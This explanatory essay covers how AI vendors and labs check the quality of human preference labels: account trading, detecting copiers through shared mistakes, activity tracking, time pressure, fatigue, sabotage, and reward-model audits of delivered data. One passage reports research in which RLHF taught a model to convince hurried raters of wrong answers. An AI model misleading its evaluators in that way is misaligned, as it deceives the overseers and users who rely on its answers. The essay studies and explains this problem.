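Face scans should stop most outright sales of accounts, because the buyer can't supply the seller's face. Rentals are harder to stop, since an owner who receives half the earnings has a reason to help the renter pass. If the owner can respond in time to 80% of checks, she will pass five in a row 33% of the time. Prolific also runs its face scans only outside studies, so a passed scan doesn't show who will complete the next study.

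Prolific's published figures don't establish its claim that its safeguards mean accounts "cannot be shared, rented, or sold". It gives a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 for its video check, but that rate doesn't count genuine owners who pass and then hand over their accounts. Prolific also says that only 55% of the people it invites from its waitlist pass onboarding. Onboarding screens for low effort as well as fraud, and the pass rate doesn't show how many accounts later change hands. Prolific accounts were among those AlgorithmWatch saw advertised, though some of the offers may have been scams.

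Stricter identity checks also collect more personal data from honest raters. On 27 October 2026 the privacy organisation noyb filed five complaints against Scale in four European countries, objecting to Outlier's biometric checks, among other practices. Its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that workers allegedly have to submit identity documents and facial video repeatedly, and that Outlier's privacy policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a rater's last interaction. Scale rejects the complaints and says that verification and monitoring protect against fraud, keep clients' information confidential and ensure accurate payments. Regulators have not yet established any wrongdoing.

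### Why shared mistakes are telling

A vendor can also use the labels themselves to find linked accounts. HumanSignal tells managers that two raters whose work looks suspiciously identical may be sharing answers. But good raters also agree with each other, so the vendor should check whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose two raters answer the same 100 two-option gold questions and each gets 90 right. The table shows how many questions we would expect both to get right or both to get wrong.

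| | They work independently | One copies half her answers from the other | One copies everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 9 | 0 |

If one rater copies half her answers from another, the two share only 6% more right answers but 5.5 times as many wrong ones. A single shared mistake is therefore stronger evidence of copying than 30 shared right answers.

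This assumes all the questions are equally difficult. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 contain something only a specialist would notice, such as a wrong drug dose, and that careful lay raters get each of these wrong 70% of the time and each of the other 90 wrong 3% of the time. Each rater still gets about ten questions wrong, but two raters who have never been in contact will share about five mistakes on average, and six or more about 37% of the time.

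The vendor should therefore give most weight to mistakes that few other raters make. In about one in 12,000 pairs of independent raters, both will miss three or more of the same easy questions. A workforce of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs, so if the vendor compares them all, about 40 innocent pairs will share at least three mistakes. If the vendor required four shared mistakes, it would flag fewer than one innocent pair on average, but it would also miss more copiers, especially accurate ones who have few mistakes to share.

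The method needs known answers, so it can't identify shared mistakes on close preference pairs. Even on gold questions, it shows that mistakes have a common source but not what that source is. Two accounts may show the same rare mistakes because one person uses both, or because their users have the same leaked answer list, use the same chatbot or learned a rule from the same badly informed reviewer.

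### Devices, payments and working hours

Records of devices, payments and working hours can help narrow down the cause. Two accounts that use the same computer, have the same payment details and are never active at the same time may belong to one person. An account that is active 20 hours a day probably has more than one user. Irani describes Indian workers who couldn't get their own Mechanical Turk accounts, so they shared a login, worked around the clock and divided the wages.

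A shared account's quality record averages the work of everyone who uses it, so it doesn't describe any one of them. If three people do equal amounts of work and score 95%, 90% and 60% on gold questions, the account averages about 82% and would usually pass a long test with an 80% pass mark.

Repeated items can reveal account sharing, but the vendor may misread the result. Suppose a careful rater matches her own earlier label 95% of the time, and two careful raters match each other 73% of the time. If two careful people take turns at random on one account, its labels will match on 84% of repeated items. The self-consistency formula would then give an effort rate of 0.76, and the vendor would conclude that one careless person was using the account.

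Links between accounts also lead to false accusations, because people who live together may share a connection, a computer or a bank account. Suppose 400 of a vendor's 10,000 accounts belong to honest raters who share a connection with a housemate, and another 200 share connections because their owners run several accounts each. If the vendor bans every account with a shared connection, two thirds of its bans are wrong. Banning only the accounts that also share rare mistakes would protect most of the honest raters, but the vendor would catch fewer of the people with several accounts.

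Irani reports that Amazon suspended Mechanical Turk workers, including a mother and son, for conduct it later accepted as legitimate under pressure from workers. Suspended workers may lose access to wages they have already earned, and companies that reinstate them don't compensate them for income lost while suspended. One rater in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had earned roughly $20 to $30 for three days of comparing model answers for Outlier. Outlier then suspended the rater's account for an alleged policy breach, paid nothing, and never properly answered the rater's inquiry. The rater is anonymous and the alleged breach may have been real, but without an explanation the rater had no way to contest the allegation.

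### Good work on someone else's account

Victor told Tudor that he kept getting work because his work was good, and that many others lost their accounts for submitting poor work. He had an obvious reason to praise himself, but he could have been right. A correct solution to a chemistry problem is equally useful to a lab whether the person who wrote it lives in Canada or Kenya.

Evidence from Mechanical Turk suggests that vendors can mistake raters who are poorly matched to a task for fraudulent ones. In 2018, researchers using the platform noticed nonsensical survey answers from respondents with identical locations and suspected bots. Irani cites a study in which the research firm CloudResearch found that the answers came from people, often in South Asia. These workers did worse than American workers on some tasks but better on tasks that drew on their own cultural knowledge.

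A lab that believed all of these workers were American would have misread both results. Similarly, if a lab wants to know which of two replies sounds more natural to people in Spain, a thoughtful answer from someone in Nairobi using a Spanish account doesn't show that. The lab might train its model on the answer as if it were a Spanish person's preference, and gold questions about grammar or facts wouldn't reveal the mistake.

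Expert work has a similar problem. A lab may hire a physician because nobody else on the project can recognise an unsafe treatment plan. If she rents her account to a capable biology graduate, he may answer most questions well but miss the few that needed a physician. If the lab finds a serious mistake, retraining the physician won't help, and the lab doesn't know who the graduate is.

A traded account can also breach confidentiality, even if the person using it produces good labels. Raters on OpenAI's Project Lily read real users' conversations, and on such a project a traded account would let an unidentified person read them too. AlgorithmWatch reporters asked Outlier whether traded accounts could give malicious people access to sensitive material, and the company didn't answer the question in its statement.

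## Timers, activity tracking and tired or indifferent raters

Vendors can spot a shared account from its working hours, but they record time mainly to decide what to pay and whether a rater is too slow. They may also treat the records as evidence of effort. A rater who finishes a long task in seconds probably hasn't read it, and one whose mouse stops moving may have left her desk.

### What vendors record

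Mercor requires its contractors to install Insightful, a program that times their work and may take periodic screenshots. Contractors start the timer when they begin a task and stop it when they pause, and they are not supposed to add or edit hours themselves. Mercor pays for hours actually worked even if the work was poor, though poor work can get a contractor removed from the project. It doesn't pay for spam or for time spent on other things. In Mercor's example, a contractor who logs six hours but does no project work for four of them is paid for two. Contractors whose hours Mercor has to subtract manually shouldn't expect to stay on the project.

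Hourly pay removes one reason to rush, because a rater earns nothing extra by finishing a task early. But it gives her a reason to leave the timer running, so the vendor needs some record of when she worked. If the vendor pays a fixed amount per task, she has a reason to rush and no reason to leave the timer running.

Some vendors also try to measure how busy a rater is. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes working for an unnamed AI training platform. Its software treated mouse movement as work, and a productivity score below 65% could restrict his access to tasks. He didn't object to the timer, since he expected people to cheat if they reported their own hours. But his score fell whenever he sat still to read, so he made a habit of moving the mouse while reading. Eventually he stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching videos.

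A rater might spend ten minutes comparing two long answers, reading for four minutes without touching the mouse, then typing and clicking for six. If the software counts only the six minutes, she scores 60%, below the threshold. A rater who clicks through the same task without reading scores 100%. If careful readers respond as Salomons did, the longest answers will go to raters who accept a low score or skip the reading.

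### Fast work and slow work

Time records are good at exposing implausibly fast work. Two 500-word answers take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a rater who chooses between them after 20 seconds could have read only about 80 words. If she does this all day, her labels are probably worthless.

A single fast label is weaker evidence of carelessness, because some answers are obviously bad. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes a chatbot that was asked for words made from seven letters, suggested "wagon" and then repeated "WOKE" 42 times. A careful rater could reject that answer in seconds.

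Slow work reveals much less about whether a rater is paying attention. A rater can open a task, watch television for five minutes and then click at random. Her time will look normal, and a screenshot will show the right page. A vendor could learn more by comparing her times across tasks. Careful raters usually take longer over longer answers, so someone who spends five minutes on every pair, whether it has 200 words or 2,000, probably isn't reading them all. But this comparison wouldn't catch a rater who reads every word while thinking about something else.

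Time records can also be wrong because raters are afraid of looking slow. For *You Could Be Next*, the Verge feature that is the English original of Katya's story, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. One of them, a television writer called Chris, worked for Mercor. Tracking software called Insightful timed him to the second and, if he didn't type for a few minutes, showed a prompt asking whether he had been working. He saw colleagues admit on Slack that they had gone over the target time, and the next day they were gone. He began switching the timer off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he went over the target.

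Chris also said that Mercor could deduct time the software flagged as unproductive. Mercor says it never withholds pay automatically and that a person first examines the screenshots, activity and context. Both accounts may be true, but a reviewer can't tell from a screenshot of long instructions whether the contractor was reading them or had left the room.

Unpaid work makes unrealistic time targets look realistic. If a rater paid $50 an hour spends five hours on a task but logs only 3.5, she earns $35 for each hour she worked. A manager who relies on the log will conclude that 3.5 hours is enough, and may use that figure to set the next target.

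Another Mercor contractor, a retail expert, had to write requests that an AI model couldn't handle. Her target fell from eight hours per task to five, then 3.5. She turned Insightful off and asked chatbots for help. Vendors told Dzieza they need tracking software to record hours and to stop people from using AI. The shorter target gave her a reason to use AI, and the software didn't record her doing so because it was off.

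### Time limits on Google's raters

In 2023, contractors working on Google's chatbot Bard for vendors including Appen and Accenture told Alba about frenzied deadlines. According to internal documents, they had as little as three minutes to audit some answers.

Three minutes may be enough to judge tone. The guidelines told raters that they could judge helpfulness from what they already knew or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. But the contractors also assessed answers about medication doses and state laws without expertise in those subjects. Google said that some of the contractors who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. If so, a short deadline would be more reasonable, as long as nobody later treated the rating as evidence that the answer was correct.

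Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system was flagging workers for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen didn't respond to her questions.

Raters were still complaining about deadlines two years later. In Bansal's September 2025 Guardian article, which Casilli reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, Rachael Sawyer, who worked for GlobalLogic, said she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and that the pressure had led to anxiety and panic attacks. Another GlobalLogic rater said her limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 after six months. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

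Halving a time limit can more than halve the time available for checking facts, because reading the answers takes just as long as before. Two 500-word answers take about four minutes to read, so cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 reduces the time left for everything else from 26 minutes to 11, or by 58%.

A third worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said GlobalLogic first told her to put quality before speed, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not to worry about what she was producing. One of her tasks was to enter information about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in. Google says it uses ratings to help measure its systems, so hurried ratings can make those measurements wrong.

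Workers at other vendors make similar complaints. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Of the 69% who had to meet estimated task times, more than half said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% had skipped tasks for this reason, and 33% did so every week. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for raters in general.

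Some of these workers described pay rules that give raters a reason to hurry. A rater at the vendor Telus said that if a video took ten minutes to review and the estimate was five, Telus paid for five. At $14 an hour, she would earn $7 for an hour of such work. A former Outlier worker said that on some projects a task expired after an hour and paid nothing. A rater still checking an answer after 59 minutes could lose the whole hour's pay by not submitting a guess.

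### What haste and fatigue do to labels

Some raters work when they are tired. Mercor offered Katya her second project at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake. Dzieza also describes contractors exchanging tips for fighting off sleep while they waited for tasks.

Little direct evidence shows how much this harms the labels of professional raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit whether changes in a rater's state during a session distort preference labels, but treats the distortion only as a possibility. The closest experiments are small or study something slightly different.

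Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people limited time, such as three to ten minutes, to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

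This is good evidence that a model trained to please people working under time limits can mislead them. It doesn't show how much the time limits contributed, because Wen and colleagues compared models and didn't compare longer and shorter limits. More time may not be enough, since OpenAI's code reviewers took a median of 50 minutes and still missed many planted bugs. But if a lab trains a model on hurried ratings, the model may learn to make errors that hurried raters miss, which would make the next round of ratings less reliable.

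*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) measured fatigue in preference labelling more directly. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters chose between two answers, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used the paper's new method. But each group had only five people, so one unusually tired or careless person could account for much of the difference.

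Fatigue may also show up as repeated labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the mood of texts in successive batches. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average, and by the sixth and seventh batches this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9. For two of the three, runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch onwards, and agreement fell most steeply in the same batches.

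That pattern fits people labeling without paying attention, but a change in the texts could also produce longer runs of the same label. If three labels are equally common and appear in random order, the average run is 1.5 texts. If one label applies to 60% of texts and the other two to 20% each, even a careful rater's runs will average about 1.8.

In preference work, runs of same-side choices are easier to interpret if the software randomises which answer appears on the left. Any given ten careful choices in a row then have only about a one in 1,000 chance of all being the left-hand answer. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, randomised positions and discarded work from people who almost always chose the same side. It also let raters take breaks, and it shuffled the order of the 200 comparisons for each group so that tiredness would not always affect the same items.

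Randomising the order of answers doesn't expose a tired rater who always picks the longer one. *PARIKSHA* (2024) found that people slightly preferred longer answers in a multilingual comparison of models. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Neither result shows that the preference grows with fatigue, and some longer answers are better.

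Label quality doesn't always decline steadily over a long job. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether phrases in research papers were annoying. Each was given 80 hidden repeats, and one gave the same label again on 61 of them, the other on 67. One of the two labelled 5.6% of phrases from a group of recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, but her overall rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each batch. She labelled the batches on different days, so her standard may have changed between sessions without her getting careless as she went along.

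### The last hour of a shift

Vendors could use scores they already have to look for tired raters, but most of the gold-question rules described earlier use a running total or a rater's latest answers, which mix good hours with bad ones.

Suppose a rater labels 40 pairs an hour for five hours a day, five days a week, and one item in 20 is a gold question with two options. She works carefully for four hours and is exhausted in the fifth. Over four weeks, her expected results would be:

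| Part of the shift | Effort rate η | Gold questions | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four hours | 0.95 | 160 | 156 | 97.5% |
| Fifth hour | 0.2 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Whole shift | 0.8 | 200 | 180 | 90% |

A rater who gives careful attention to 38 pairs in each of her first four hours, but only eight in her fifth, has an overall score comfortably above an 80% pass mark. A rater who ignores a fifth of her items at all hours gets the same score. If the vendor scored each hour separately, it would see that the first rater needs a shorter shift. At $50 an hour, the vendor pays $1.32 for each of her careful labels in the first four hours and $6.25 in the fifth.

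Hourly scores are noisier because each one uses fewer questions. If the vendor investigated everyone who got 30 or fewer of the 40 last-hour questions right, it would catch this rater about 98% of the time. It would also flag, by chance, about five of every 1,000 raters whose accuracy was 90% at all hours, which is few enough for the vendor to talk to each one about working hours.

Easy gold questions may miss a tired rater who can spot obvious winners but no longer reads pairs that are close in quality. The vendor could also check how often she picks the longer answer. If she picks it 55% of the time in her first hour and 75% in her fifth, a week's labels would be enough to show that the change is probably not due to chance. The vendor would have to assign tasks in random order, because otherwise the longer answers might be better more often in the later pairs.

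Repeating morning items in the evening could also help, but people often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. A vendor that expected careful raters to match themselves 95% of the time would calculate an effort rate of 0.4 from that result. Consistency was low when people had originally called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. A vendor should likewise count only the repeated items on which the rater first gave a stronger preference, or it will mistake weak preferences for tiredness.

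### Random choices and sabotage

The contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one wanted to sabotage the models' training, unlike tired raters, who may want to do well. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The next table shows what different checks would record for three kinds of bad rater. It assumes that each pair has an obvious winner, and that the third rater picks her targets for sabotage at random each time and is otherwise always right.

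| Check | Random choice every time | Worst answer every time | Worst answer one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 50% correct | 0% correct | 90% correct |
| Agreement with a careful rater | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Repeated items | 50% match | 100% match | 82% match |
| Attention checks with two options | 50% passed | Can pass all | Can pass all |
| Time per task | Can look normal | Can look normal | Can look normal |

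Gold questions quickly expose a rater who always chooses at random or always picks the worst answer. Repeated items would miss a rater who always picks the worst answer, because those choices are consistent. Occasional sabotage is much harder to find. A rater who reverses one label in ten would score 90% on gold questions, the same as an honest rater who guesses on a fifth of her items, and both would usually pass.

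A rater who constantly sabotages her labels can still provide useful information if the lab recognises what she is doing. Dawid and Skene's method, which weights raters by their estimated accuracy, would give a rater who is wrong 90% of the time a weight of −2.20 and count each of her votes as one for the opposite answer. This works only if she is consistent and most other raters are honest. Cox's contractor switched between random and deliberately bad choices, which would make the labels less informative.

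The contractor was probably right about having little effect on a large project. One saboteur among 1,000 equally productive raters spoils 0.1% of the labels, and each reversed label cancels out one correct label, so the lab loses roughly the work of two raters. On a specialist project with 30 raters, one saboteur spoils 3.3%. The effect also grows if many raters are equally resentful, which depends partly on how the vendor treats them.

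### Pay, insecurity and the case for better conditions

Dzieza traces much of the pressure on raters to the way labs buy data. A lab often pauses a project to see how the new data affects its model, then asks for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task longer, the vendor's original cost estimate is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or tries to make people work faster. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects continued, demands rose, time limits got shorter and pay fell.

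In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and had about 5,000 people in its Slack workspace. Workers who joined the replacement project found the same job at $16 an hour. They also lost their support channels and could no longer message one another, which made it harder to ask what an unclear rule meant. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that projects can change or end at any time and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

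Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose account Longreads (2026) excerpted, was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her it tries to give people as much notice as possible. Raters who expect to lose a project next week have little reason to learn its guidelines thoroughly. They may also accept work when they are exhausted, because they don't know when more will come.

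In a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, some US legislators argued that surveillance and low wages put the quality of AI systems at risk. The worker accounts support part of this argument. They describe people who avoided reading tasks because of a mouse tracker, used a chatbot after a target fell, or rushed because overtime was unpaid. In these cases the vendor could have improved the work by changing its own rules, and more tracking would probably have made it worse.

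The argument that higher pay improves labels is less certain. Well-paid raters have more to lose if a vendor dismisses them, but at least one of Project Lily's well-paid raters still found the work monotonous, and higher pay doesn't make an exhausted rater attentive. Longer time limits, paid reading time and shorter shifts more directly address the causes that raters describe. A vendor that pays by the hour would still need a timer to check hours, but it could judge the labels separately.

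Vendors could test this fairly easily. If Mercor used the same gold questions before and after its pay cut, it could compare the scores of people who worked at both rates. A vendor could also give a random half of its raters more time. To detect a rise in gold scores from 85% to 90%, it would need roughly 700 gold answers from each group. If each rater answered 50 gold questions a week, 14 people per group could supply them in a week, though more people would be better because some raters are much more careful than others.

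## What the lab can see in the delivered data

A lab that buys preference data receives a file of prompts, pairs of answers and labels, sometimes with an ID for each rater and a time for each label. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*, a buyer's guide from HumanSignal, warns that a file can have the right number of pairs and every field filled in, yet contain labels from people who clicked through to meet a quota. If the vendor leaves out the rater IDs, the lab can't tell whether 500 poor labels came from one person or fifty.

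### Relabelling a sample

HumanSignal's guide recommends a paid pilot of 200 to 500 pairs, including both clear winners and close calls, before a full purchase. The lab should calculate agreement itself, separately for each kind of task, and ask what share of the pairs were close. It should also ask what share of finished labels reviewers check, because that share often falls under production pressure and vendors rarely tell buyers. HumanSignal sells annotation software and data services, so the guide is partly an advertisement, but a lab can do all of this without buying either.

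A pilot works well for finding factual mistakes. If the lab's experts check 300 factual labels and find nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A pilot works less well for preferences. On pairs where careful people split 77 to 23, raters who guess on a fifth of the items agree with the lab's staff only three percentage points less often, and with 300 pairs, chance alone could cause a difference of about that size. The vendor also knows which job is the pilot and can put its best raters on it.

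Sampling a whole delivery takes less work than checking raters one by one. At that level of disagreement, an expert needs roughly 2,800 labels to test one rater. The same number is enough to judge the average effort rate of an entire delivery, and is under 3% of a delivery of 100,000 labels. But the average doesn't show how guessing is spread across raters. It is the same whether one rater in ten always guesses or all ten guess on a tenth of their items.

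The lab can also send the same pairs to two vendors, so that neither gets easier items. If one vendor matches the lab's staff on 66% of 1,000 pairs and the other on 62%, the difference is barely large enough to rule out chance. Agreement between the vendors doesn't prove quality, because some raters work on several platforms, so both vendors may employ the same people, and raters at both may consult the same chatbot.

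A lab could save staff time by having a model do the relabelling, but it would then judge raters against labels that include the model's mistakes. Some earlier public datasets used GPT-4 to label answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* argues that this limited their quality to GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better answer. Newer models are better judges, but a rater who is right where the model is wrong would still look careless to the lab.

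If the file identifies each rater by number, the lab can look for raters who contradict themselves without paying for repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted scores that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent. The typical rater routinely showed such differences, so a lab that dismissed everyone who showed some inconsistency would have few raters left.

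### Asking a reward model about the labels

Since the lab will train a reward model anyway, it can use one to test the data. It trains the model on, say, 80% of the delivery and measures its pairwise accuracy on the other 20%. Pairwise accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose.

A reward model's accuracy on test labels is hard to interpret. An accuracy of 65% could mean that raters worked carefully on pairs of similar quality, or that they were careless on pairs where one answer was clearly better. The test labels also come from the same raters as the training labels. If lay raters keep choosing a well-written answer with a wrong drug dose, the reward model learns to prefer such answers, and its measured accuracy rises when it predicts the same mistake in the test labels.

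The lab can also use the model to find individual labels worth checking:

1. Divide the delivery into five parts.
2. Train a reward model on four of them and have it predict the labels in the fifth.
3. Repeat until every label has a prediction from a model that never saw it.
4. Send the labels that the models considered least likely to an expert.

This works best on clear pairs. Suppose raters have an effort rate of 0.8 and the reward model predicts careful people's preferences perfectly. If 95% of careful people prefer the first answer and a rater chose the second, there is a 71% chance that she was guessing. If only 55% prefer the first, the chance is 22%, barely above the 20% for a label picked at random. If most of the raters are laypeople, many of the surprising labels will come from experts, such as a pharmacist who spots a wrong dose.

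Labs publish little about how they check delivered data. NVIDIA's HelpSteer papers, which describe how the company filtered its labels, are among the more detailed recent accounts. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions filtering to maintain data quality, and Anthropic's for Claude 4 discusses the platforms that supply workers. Neither reports what share of labels the lab relabelled, how often its staff disagreed with raters, or whether it ever refused a delivery.

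### An experiment with reversed labels

Wu, who also ran the swapped-choice experiment, tested whether pairwise accuracy would reveal bad labels. Wu used Anthropic's public preference dataset, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing, and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random. The test labels were left unchanged. Wu then trained two reward models on the results: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, five times under each condition, and Gemma-2-2B, with two billion parameters, three times.

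Wu measured accuracy and the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. With 10% of the labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. According to a curve fitted to the results, its margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed, and Gemma's halved at 32.6%.

Accuracy barely moves because it counts only which answer scores higher, and ignores by how much. If p is the share of careful people who prefer the first answer and the lab reverses a share s of labels at random, the chance that a recorded label favours the first answer is

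q = ½ + (1 − 2s)·(p − ½)

This is the effort-rate formula with η = 1 − 2s, so reversing 10% of labels does the same damage as raters who guess on a fifth of their items. As long as s is below 50%, the majority still favours the same answer. With enough data, a reward model would still rank the two answers correctly, but it would learn a smaller difference between their scores:

score difference = ln[q / (1 − q)]

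The table compares DeBERTa's measured results with the score difference that this formula gives for a pair on which 95% of careful people agree.

| Labels reversed | Equivalent effort rate | Measured fall in accuracy | Measured share of pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Calculated score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | | | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 points | 11% | 1.82 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 points | | 1.21 |
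| 30% | 0.4 | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points | 44% | 0 |

By this formula, the difference would halve at about 15% for such clear pairs and at 25% for very close ones. DeBERTa's 16.3% falls within this range, but Gemma's 32.6% is higher than the formula allows for any pair, so Gemma's scores can't have followed the label probabilities exactly. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Such a trend would matter because commercial reward models often have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more.

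A smaller margin does no harm by itself, because halving every score difference would not change how the reward model ranks answers. But when a lab adds several reward signals together, as OpenAI did before its overly agreeable ChatGPT update, the weakened signal counts for less unless the lab rescales it.

The table also shows that with 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa's predictions changed on about 11% of the test pairs, although accuracy fell by less than one point. About 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since training the same model twice rarely gives identical results.

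The correlation between reward scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29, when Wu reversed 30% of the labels. With half reversed, it fell back to 0.15, but longer answers still tended to rank higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The model can't have learned this from the labels, because at 50% they carried no information. This suggests that a reward model may rely on length when the labels contain little information.

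### Mistakes on close pairs

Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, with DeBERTa ranking 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal and raised that share to 40%, almost as high as when half of all labels were reversed at random.

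This is surprising, because a single wrong label on a clear pair changes a reward model more than one on a close pair. Wu's explanation is that the model learns mostly from close pairs. That is plausible, since a reward model soon gets obvious pairs right, but the experiment doesn't test it directly and used only one corruption rate and one dataset.

The experiment is also less like ordinary carelessness than like a workforce in which everyone makes the same mistake, such as choosing the longer answer whenever the better one isn't obvious. A careless rater who flips a coin on close pairs reverses about half of those labels, which removes information. Wu reversed all of them, which teaches the model the opposite preference. If the result holds, shared mistakes do the most harm on the pairs where gold questions and the search for surprising labels work worst.

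Wu tested how corrupted labels affect the choice of answers by having another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored that pick. Picking with the model trained on the original labels improved the score by 0.335, but the model trained on 50% reversed labels brought no improvement. The test favours the original labels because the scoring model was trained on them, and Wu didn't run full reinforcement learning. All the corrupted models gave their own picks higher scores when they had more answers to choose from, but the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, even if the scores are meaningless.

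Better tests can detect the corruption. Comparing several models trained on clean labels with several trained on partly reversed labels revealed it even when only 10% of the labels were reversed. Comparing one model of each kind revealed it 64% of the time at 10%, and every time at 20% and above. But a lab rarely has a clean version of the delivered data for comparison. It could train a reference model on labels from its own staff, though a difference between the models might only mean that raters and staff have different tastes.

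The measured drop in accuracy also depends on the lab's choice of test set. Wu left the test labels unchanged, but a lab that tests on part of the same delivery has errors in its test labels too. With 10% of all labels reversed, DeBERTa's measured accuracy would fall by about four points instead of 0.9. A drop that large is easier to notice, but the lab would need to know what accuracy to expect on those pairs.

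### Tolerating noise

Published research disagrees about how much random error matters. Wu cites earlier work in which reward models still performed well when up to 30–40% of labels were randomly reversed. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which noisy or reversed labels made the final language model considerably worse. They also cite studies that found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

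Training may tolerate random label errors, because they cancel out with enough data, but the lab has to pay for the extra labels. When the two responses in a pair are close in quality, the information in each label is proportional to (1 − 2s)², where s is the share of labels that are reversed. The lab would need about 1.6 times as many labels to make up for 10% reversals, 2.8 times as many for 20%, and 6.3 times as many for 30%.

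Liu and colleagues think a lab can probably do little about bad labels once they arrive. The usual remedies are to remove suspicious labels or to change the training so that each label counts for less. One method, label smoothing, treats a label as 90% certain instead of 100%, which keeps the model from fitting every mistake. But it also weakens correct labels, and it doesn't help when raters share an error. Someone who poisons preference data can do even more damage, because they can choose which labels to falsify.

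### Faults that surfaced later

Sometimes a person has to read the data to find the problem. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset labeled by GPT-4, had a bug in its scoring software that better raters would not have prevented. According to Wu, correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

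Complaints about a commercial vendor are harder to assess. In August 2025, two months after Meta invested in Scale AI, TechCrunch reported that researchers at Meta considered Scale's data poor. According to casilli.fr, which relays the report, the problems led Meta to turn to Scale's competitors Mercor and Surge. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company disputed that Scale's data had quality problems.

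Meta did use Mercor that autumn, on the project that ended with a pay cut, but large labs often buy from several vendors. Nobody has published an error rate for the data, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers or the spokesperson is right. Meta had a financial reason to defend a supplier it partly owned. The site casilli.fr calls the deal a fraud, but the complaints don't establish that.

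Outsiders can judge data when it is public. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 very difficult questions for AI models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the test, specialists wrote the questions and answers, and other experts reviewed them. These differ from preference labels, but labs also pay experts to write questions with reference answers, and those can fail in the same way.

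In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, used people and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers were not required to check an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse published a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

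Phan and colleagues replied with figures from their own reviews. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would rise to 25% if one expert's objection were enough to count, so part of the gap between the organisers' figures and FutureHouse's depends on how many experts must object. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting.

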